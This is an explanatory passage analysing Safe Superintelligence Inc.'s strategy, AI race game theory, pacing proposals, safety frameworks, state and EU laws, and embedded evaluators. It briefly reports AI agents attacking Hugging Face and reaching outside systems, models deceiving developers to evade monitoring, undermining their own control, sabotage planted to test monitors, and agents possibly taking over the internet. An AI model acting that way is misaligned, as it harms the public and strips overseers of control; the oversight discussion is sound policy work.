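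SSI is in effect betting that making its models safe will not slow it down and may even speed it up, because, as Sutskever suggests, better generalisation could make a model both more capable and easier to align. If he is wrong, SSI will have to do the same extra safety work as everybody else on a much smaller budget.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, models the safety tax as a simple game in which several teams try to build the first superintelligence. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

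A team gets 1 point if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* points if another team does, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for a competitor to win safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks that losing to a competitor is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level and one of them then lowers its own by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Each win that it takes from a competitor in this way is worth an extra *e* × *s* points. But it has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made its own system more dangerous by *d*. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

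*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

with a maximum of 1.

With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.8, each team chooses a safety level of 1/1.6, or 0.625, so the chance of disaster is 37.5 per cent. Both teams would prefer a safer race, but either would lose by being more careful on its own. With a third team, the safety level falls to 1/2.4, or about 0.417, and the chance of disaster rises to 58.3 per cent. Each team is now less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own system and more about being beaten.

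Enmity has as large an effect as the number of teams. At an enmity of 0.5, the two teams would both choose full safety. OpenAI's abandoned promise to assist a careful competitor was an attempt to lower enmity in this sense, since it would have let OpenAI's staff treat that competitor's success as partly their own.

If both teams know both capabilities, the level of safety the leader can maintain without being overtaken depends on its lead, *g*. The trailing team can win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *g*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *g* points to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can therefore hold off the challenge as long as its safety level is no higher than *g*/*e*. If *e* is 0.8, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of up to 0.75, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.125, which means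 an 87.5 per cent chance of disaster.

Close races are more common than runaway ones when capabilities are random. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is about 59 per cent, even if the leader always chooses the highest safety level it can without losing its lead, compared with 37.5 per cent when neither team knows anything about capabilities. On this model, SSI's secrecy might make the race safer, because competitors can't tell whether they need to cut corners to beat it. OpenAI's recent decision to publish its progress in perplexity could have the opposite effect. OpenAI hopes that publishing will help the industry agree on a shared measure, but without an agreement, competitors mainly learn from the figures how close they are to OpenAI.

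The game is heavily simplified, with one winner, one round, no way to sign an agreement, and the assumption that safety always reduces speed. Later models have qualified its more pessimistic results. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race that could last many rounds. They found that a team's own interest conflicts with the common good only for certain combinations of risk and race length, and that strict safety rules for every race could do more harm than good. Real labs also publish some safety techniques, which lets a competitor raise its *s* without lowering its speed as much.

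### Does a careful newcomer help?

Suppose a third team with the same range of capabilities joins the two-team race in the same game, and the other two know it will always choose the maximum safety level of 1. The original teams face somewhat more competition than before, so they lower their own safety level from 0.625 to about 0.60. The careful team wins about 7 per cent of the time, and when it does, there is no disaster.

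| Race (μ = 1, *e* = 0.8) | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 0.625 each | 37.5% |
| Two teams, capabilities known to both | Depends on the gap | About 59% on average |
| Three ordinary teams, capabilities unknown | 0.417 each | 58.3% |
| Two ordinary teams and one fully careful team, capabilities unknown | About 0.60 for the ordinary teams, 1 for the careful one | About 37.3% |

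The careful team's wins almost exactly offset the risks that the others take in response. If the others had ignored it, the chance of disaster would have fallen to about 34 per cent. This balance depends on the invented numbers. But a newcomer that starts out careful and then behaves like everybody else once it is close to winning has the same effect as an ordinary third team, which makes the race much more dangerous.

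Amodei thinks a careful company can do better than break even because it changes how its competitors behave. It publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the game, Anthropic would be raising the other teams' safety levels, which the careful newcomer in the table can't do.

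Amodei admits a tension, because a leading company has more influence but also accelerates the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages other companies to race toward both good practice and superintelligence. He considers the practices Anthropic is spreading woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the tradeoff is worth it. He also suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies about what matters to applicants.

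Amodei and Zvi agree that a company can do useful safety work without being in front. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully, and Zvi emphasizes this concession. The claim is plausible because competitors can copy a published method for detecting lies no matter who wrote it, and a recruit can praise the practices of the third-best lab. Some research does need the newest models, but outside evaluators with access to a leader's systems can do part of it without training a frontier model. METR, which isn't in the race, investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack.

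The case for staying slightly behind is therefore quite good for a lab that publishes, but it hardly applies to SSI, which has published no safety technique that others could adopt. Because SSI is secretive, it has also done little visible to speed up its competitors, so it has probably had little effect on the race either way. That would change quickly if it released a model that learns in a new way.

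### OpenAI's pauses

A company that slows down alone bears the alignment tax while its competitors don't. OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. In August it revealed that it had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in the forthcoming Astra, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026). In September, after further incidents in which its agents reached outside systems, it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had only recently resumed this work when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra.

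OpenAI says the September pause hurt it competitively, but the company stayed at the frontier. The new Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on broad measures, and InfoCity reports that it was 5.5 per cent ahead on Agents' Last Exam at a twentieth of the cost. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A leading company can apparently delay its work by several weeks for safety without losing its position.

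The effect of such a delay on a slower lab is harder to estimate. If SSI kept working through a two-month pause at OpenAI, it could gain up to two months. The gain would be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's other work continued and its staff used the time to improve the systems they train models on. A lab that is a year behind would therefore need more than six such pauses to catch up.

### Slowing everyone at once

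Employees of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in a letter in July 2026, and Amodei took up the idea on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

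He also worried that little time might be left. He wrote that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access so they could check whether a company was slowing down. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

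Altman supported the plan and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would not help a slower lab, because the leaders would keep using their best models to build better ones. Every company would be pursuing something like SSI's straight shot, with far more compute than SSI has.

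Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a law that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and the government could block models that failed independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time.

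The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks he was too generous and should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, which looks much better.

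But a wait doesn't stop research, because a company can keep using its previous model. In the earlier example of a new model every ten weeks, a 70-day wait would mean that researchers always used the previous model, so they would make 18 weeks of progress instead of 20 in ten weeks, a loss of 10 per cent. After a year, SSI, which started 12 months behind and worked at 1.5 times the normal pace with a rented model, would be 15.6 months behind instead of 18, so even the longer wait would only make SSI fall behind more slowly.

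A shared capability limit would help a slower lab more than a faster one. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to stop at a threshold until they showed they could monitor their models, SSI could keep going until it reached the same threshold. OpenAI argues for shared standards partly because they would let a cautious company slow down without losing ground to a careless one. At the threshold, SSI would need to pass the same test and let outsiders closely examine a system whose workings it has so far shown only to investors such as Nvidia.

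### Would pacing protect the leaders?

People who distrust the leading companies see the same proposals as a way to keep newcomers out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies can meet the new requirements. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. The annual payment is about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but would be 2.5 per cent of all the money SSI has ever raised. A company of 50 people would need far fewer evaluators, though, and lawmakers could exempt small labs until they train a model above some level of capability.

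Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everybody to slow down. A leading lab has an obvious reason to want its competitors to stay behind. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection is strongest against a voluntary agreement whose terms the leading labs write, and weaker against a capability limit, because those labs would reach it first.

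Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree to develop their products more slowly can look like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote a guide to reducing this risk, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei still wants companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for laws, which take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

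A slowdown may be a while off. President Trump rejected one and said that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, while China's Global Times saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks those votes will be hard to win at the current level of concern, even though four in five Americans want safety rules that might slow development. He expects enough members of both parties to support narrower measures, such as better protection against the theft of models. Those measures would matter to SSI too, but they wouldn't slow its competitors much.

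## What can the lab's safety commitments be checked against?

SSI doesn't yet face a shared limit or a mandatory slowdown, so its own promises are the main public restraint on what it builds. These promises are useful to outsiders only if they could tell that the company had broken them. The table lists SSI's main claims, taken from its website and Sutskever's interviews. The founders never explicitly promised to stay independent, but Sutskever kept the company independent when he turned Meta down.

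| Claim | What would count as a breach | Who could observe it | Known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety "always remains ahead" of capabilities | Unclear, because SSI gives no measure of either | SSI's researchers, perhaps Nvidia | Nothing |
| No products before superintelligence | SSI sells or releases a weaker model | Anybody, unless the customers keep quiet | No reported release; Sutskever says the plan may change |
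| Insulation from short-term commercial pressure | An investor's demand changes a launch date or a safety decision | Sutskever, Levy, the board and that investor | No revenue from products; Globes reports investor pressure without a source |
| Independence | Somebody buys SSI or gains a veto over its decisions | The public would see a sale, but only insiders would see a veto | SSI refused Meta in 2025; its terms with investors are secret |
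| Team, investors and business model "all aligned" with the goal | Unclear, because people can share a goal and disagree about everything else | Nobody, reliably | The founders' word |

### Which promises could SSI visibly break?

The promise about products is the easiest to check, but it has gaps. CNET's *Former OpenAI Exec Launches AI Startup With Goal of Safety Over Profits* reports two versions of it from Sutskever's launch interview with Bloomberg. The firmer version is that SSI "will not do anything else up until then". The softer one is that SSI has no "near-term intention" of selling AI products or services, an intention it could change without breaking a promise.

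SSI also decides what counts as a superintelligence. If it released Sutskever's "superintelligent 15-year-old", outsiders could reasonably say it had launched a product early, and SSI could reply that this was the superintelligence it had promised.

SSI's founders make a broader claim about commercial pressure on the company's website than Sutskever did in his Bloomberg interview, where he spoke only of large products and the race between competitors. The website claim covers short-term commercial pressures in general, which would include an investor's deadline. If the safety staff asked for two more months, but SSI launched in June because an investor had made the next funding round conditional on it, that would be a clear breach. The public would see only an ordinary launch.

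SSI's most important claim, that safety stays ahead of capability, can't be measured because SSI hasn't chosen a way to compare the two. Safety and capability have no common unit, so comparing them requires a test that involves both. For example, an engineer could compare a car's brakes with its engine by measuring the stopping distance at top speed.

SSI could make checkable safety commitments without revealing how its models learn. For example, it could announce that it would not use any model capable of a week of unsupervised AI research until its monitor caught at least 99 per cent of the sabotage attempts that outsiders planted, and name the one person who could approve an exception. Outsiders would then know which ability SSI considered dangerous, what safeguard it required and who was responsible.

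Outsiders would also know how much testing to expect. A monitor that misses one attempt in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of catching 100 in a row, so a perfect score on 100 attempts would prove little. Its chance of catching 300 in a row is only about 5 per cent. If SSI reported a perfect score on 300 independent attempts, outsiders would have fairly good evidence that the monitor met the standard for that kind of attempt. The result would no longer be valid if the model kept learning after the test.

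OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds has this form, but it still lacks the numbers that would make it enforceable.

### What a safety framework contains

Safety frameworks are supposed to supply these details. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and finds nine common elements. The last column of the table below shows what use each element has at a lab that releases nothing.

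| Element | Frameworks that include it | Use before any release |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Shows when a model has become dangerous enough to need more protection |
| Security for model weights (a model's parameters) | 11 | Makes the model harder to steal |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Little, apart from limits on staff use |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Little |
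| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Could stop a training run |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Stops the lab from underestimating its model |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Replaces the deadline that a launch would set |
| Accountability | 12 | Shows who decides and who checks |
| A process for updating the rules | 12 | Shows when the rules have changed |

SSI isn't among the twelve companies. According to 机器之心, its website in August 2026 still had little more than the mission statement and a link for job applicants. SSI doesn't seem to have published a framework since.

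A lab like SSI couldn't simply copy another company's framework, because much of the protection in a typical one begins at deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A dedicated lab would need rules about development from the start. If it had only rules about deployment, it could build a very dangerous system and use it internally for years without breaking them.

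The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to turning "safety stays ahead" into a rule. METR quotes a measure that requires companies that sign to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one their model hasn't reached. They therefore have to describe the next level of danger before reaching it. A company could still choose a poor threshold, but it couldn't wait until it had crossed one and then decide that the threshold didn't matter.

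The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that even the fuller published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's dangerous-capability thresholds, but the company's leaders can override the group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

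Companies can also weaken their rules. METR found that eight companies had conditions for halting development. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

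That record is a reason to doubt frameworks, but also a reason to publish them. Outsiders could criticise Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause because they could compare the old text with the new one. SSI may have excellent internal rules, but if it relaxed them, nobody outside would notice.

SSI's small size isn't much of an excuse for not publishing a framework either. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has published one that covers four types of danger, including automated AI research. Two of SSI's shareholders, Nvidia and Alphabet (through Google DeepMind), also have frameworks on METR's list. Nvidia's includes conditions for halting development, so Nvidia would be asking for nothing unusual if it asked SSI for the same.

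### Pledges and grades

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that they agreed to publish safety frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. SSI launched a month later, so it couldn't have been an original signatory. Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025, but SSI doesn't appear to be among them.

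There is no public sign that SSI has signed the EU code of practice either. That is weaker evidence of reluctance than the missing framework, because the code helps companies comply with rules for models on the European market, and SSI has no models there. The Seoul commitments would have suited SSI better, because a company can publish thresholds for a model it hasn't built.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade SSI. It chose the nine companies in its index mainly because they had highly capable models deployed, or had deployed them in the past and were still investing in new ones. A lab with no models is therefore normally left out, however dangerous its research becomes. The institute does make exceptions, and it kept DeepSeek for another round partly because the company was investing in superintelligence-level research, even though it had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

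Many of the institute's 37 indicators, such as safety benchmark scores and watermarks on a model's output, wouldn't work for SSI. But twelve cover safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability, and a company can provide evidence on most of those without releasing anything. These twelve include the company's legal structure, its strategy for controlling very powerful AI, and its monitoring of models in internal use. The institute also surveys companies about internal deployment and whistleblowing, and SSI could answer those questions now without revealing any research.

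A grade would still have limited value. The institute relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies tell it, and admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety, so SSI would probably get a low grade even if its unpublished safety work were very good. Companies that do publish have also received low grades. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D+ for existential safety.

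One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Endorsing it would be awkward for a dedicated lab such as SSI, which would have to be willing to stop pursuing its only goal until other scientists agreed that it could safely continue.

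### A lab with no revenue and no product

Some of the same checks are now law, but the laws were mostly written for large companies. A lab in California might have 50 employees, no revenue and no released model, yet have just begun a training run that will use more than 10²⁶ operations. With 10,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 116 days. SSI may or may not have done a training run that large.

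California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats any company that starts such a run as a "frontier developer". A company is a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have the heaviest duties, including to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as METR quotes the law.

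The imagined lab has none of these duties, even if investors have just given it $5 billion, because investment isn't revenue. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the lab. If the same 50 people worked for Microsoft, they would be part of a large frontier developer, so the duties would apply.

| Duty | What triggers it | Before launch | On launch day, still with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
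| California: publish and follow a safety framework | Compute and revenue | No | No |
| California: send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Compute and revenue | No | No |
| California: report critical safety incidents to the state | Compute | Yes | Yes |
| California: make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Compute | Yes | Yes |
| California: protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Compute | Yes | Yes |
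| California: publish a transparency report on a new model | Compute and release | No | Yes, a basic one |
| New York: publish and follow a safety framework | Compute, revenue and a link to New York | No | No |
| EU: assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Compute and release in the EU | No | Yes, if it launches there |

The second row is the most awkward for a straight-shot lab. California collects summaries of catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, and the hypothetical lab uses its models only internally. Yet Anthropic will send the state these summaries and the lab will not, because the lab sells nothing.

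The SB 53 duties that do apply to the lab are useful. The lab would have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A small lab that hid such an incident would be breaking the law without facing those penalties, and hardly anybody outside the lab could find out.

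The ban on false statements could in principle apply to SSI's claim that safety always remains ahead, if SSI has started a large enough training run. In practice, the claim's vagueness protects the company. A prosecutor would have to prove the claim materially false without an agreed measure of safety or capability, and the law exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

If the lab launched the model, it would have to publish a basic transparency report, with details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Under SB 53, giving others access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment, so a private trial with a few trusted testers might not require even the basic report.

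The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which adds another delay. If the lab launched on 1 March 2027 and earned $600 million by the end of December, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. It could therefore sell what it believed to be a superintelligence for ten months before California required it to have a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A lab with billions from investors and no sales could easily have met that test. Amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly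 in New York, so it might not apply to a lab that works only in Palo Alto until the lab launched a product.

Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law that the Future of Life Institute compares with its indicators. Whether it would apply to the imagined lab also depends on whether its main duties have a revenue threshold and whether it covers models used only inside the company. If it matches California's law on both points, the heaviest duties wouldn't apply to the lab in Illinois either.

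The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for these duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. But the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the lab has few or no obligations under these rules as long as it releases nothing in Europe. This is open to some dispute for powerful models that a company uses internally, because the act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

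If the lab launched its model in Europe, it would immediately have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and produce technical documentation. If it had planned the launch in advance, it would also have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The imagined lab has no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, a small amount for a company with billions in the bank.

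Exempting developers with low revenue is a sensible way to spare struggling start-ups from paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to which developers have dangerous AI. Lawmakers could fix most of the problem by applying the framework and internal-use duties to any developer that exceeds a compute threshold and also spends more than a certain amount on compute. They would have to keep lowering the compute threshold as training methods became more efficient.

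### Letting outsiders in

An embedded evaluator could check things that no law currently requires SSI to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, though Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, depends on Anthropic for a large contract.

OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each has a different job, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

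Apollo's work is the most relevant to SSI because none of its questions requires a released product. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out terms under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control. They will also examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

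Critics think the access falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than his pledge of "employee level" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

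In October, METR had proposed that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than this.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and calls the four assessors credible, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair, because an evaluator who sees only what the company selects can find serious problems but can't rule out problems elsewhere. Suppose a company runs ten large experiments with its newest model and gives the evaluator access to seven, chosen at random. If one experiment contains a serious incident, the evaluator has a 70 per cent chance of getting access to it. If the company chooses the seven and knows where the incident is, the chance may be zero.

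As a partial remedy, Apollo negotiated permission to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Readers of its report should then at least learn that three experiments were off limits, even if they never learn what happened in them.

Time is another constraint. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent only six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. SSI has far fewer people and projects, so an evaluator could cover more of the company in the same time. But the visit would also be more intrusive, because a team the size of Apollo's would equal more than a tenth of SSI's known staff.

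SSI has announced no evaluators. It could start with two or three, working under strict confidentiality rules, and they would not have to rush to meet a launch date.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that it also called on the labs to bring in embedded evaluators.

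The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It has still had some effect, since OpenAI says its embedded assessments support the commitments it made there. Mowshowitz worries that judging OpenAI against the accord lowers the standard. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, so the company may keep the weaker promise and quietly drop the stronger one.

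SSI didn't sign, although two of the signatories, or their parent companies, are among its shareholders. It may not have been invited to the White House, since the guests ran much larger companies. It could still adopt the same controls now. An external auditor and a board committee would be especially informative at SSI, whose board members are unknown.

### Employees, courts and investors

SSI's employees know more than any evaluator would learn in four months. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, or using contracts to silence them. To be protected, these staff must reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protections apply whatever the developer's revenue, but only large developers must provide an anonymous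 internal reporting channel.

Anonymous reporting would be hard at a company of 50. If three people run the safety tests and somebody reports a hidden result, managers would have only three people to suspect. The researcher might also own shares worth millions and struggle to find another employer working on the same problem. California's whistleblower protections may not cover staff in Tel Aviv. SSI hasn't published a whistleblowing policy, so outsiders can't tell whether it offers more than the legal minimum.

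Lawsuits can reveal what companies prefer to keep private. Musk's suit against OpenAI, for example, made public the details of Sutskever's memo on Altman. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after incidents that the state's attorney general described as showing a loss of control. That case could force OpenAI to produce internal records. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed or an incident has become public, which is too late to prevent the failures that worry SSI's founders most.

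Investors can ask questions earlier. Nvidia says it obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before it invested, and SSI had good reason to answer honestly, because securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything material. But the answers are private, and an investor's decision to invest gives the public little assurance about safety. An investor might learn that SSI's learning method works well but its monitoring doesn't, invest anyway, and have no duty to tell the public.

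### How much secrecy does safety need?

SSI has a respectable argument for keeping its methods private. If it has found a much better way for models to learn, a detailed paper would help careless competitors and hostile governments build dangerous systems sooner, and publication can't be undone. Secrecy also makes theft harder, because thieves don't know what to look for.

Some safety results are sensitive too. If SSI announced that its monitor had passed the test for models that can do a week of AI research, it would also reveal that it had such a model, which could be a useful clue for competitors.

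But this argument justifies keeping much less secret than SSI does. SSI could disclose its directors' names, its whistleblowing policy, who can stop a training run, and whether it has written thresholds, and none of this would help anybody train a model. SB 53 already makes a similar distinction for large developers. They may redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

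When details are too sensitive to publish, a confidential audit is better than silence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how one can work. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then released a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

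METR assessed whole companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies release. This makes it unusually suitable for a lab taking a straight shot at superintelligence. SSI could take part repeatedly for years without launching anything.

The weak point is that the companies approve the disclosures. A lab that had failed badly could refuse to let the auditor mention it. SSI and its auditor could prevent this by agreeing on a short list of public questions before the audit begins:

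- Did SSI have written thresholds and safeguards before training started?
- Did it run every test on schedule?
- Did any model cross a threshold before the required safeguard was ready?
- Did anybody override the person responsible for safety?
- Did SSI refuse the auditor anything it had asked for?

The auditor would publish a yes-or-no answer to each question. It could delay some answers by a few months to avoid alerting competitors to a breakthrough, unless there was an urgent danger, which it would report to the government at once. OpenAI's programme also has disclosure periods before assessors publish.

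SSI could even commit itself to rules that it didn't want to publish. It would write down its thresholds and safeguards, add random characters so that nobody could guess the text, run the file through a standard hash function, and publish the short string that results, called a hash. Nobody could work out the rules from the hash, but anyone who later received the file could recompute the hash and see whether SSI had changed a word. A dishonest lab might publish hashes of several sets of rules and later reveal only the most convenient set, so SSI should publish only one hash for each training run, before the run starts.

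A fingerprint can't show whether the rules are good or whether anybody follows them, so an auditor would still need to read the file and inspect the company. But the fingerprint would take SSI almost no effort to produce, and it would prevent the company from deciding afterwards what "ahead" had meant.
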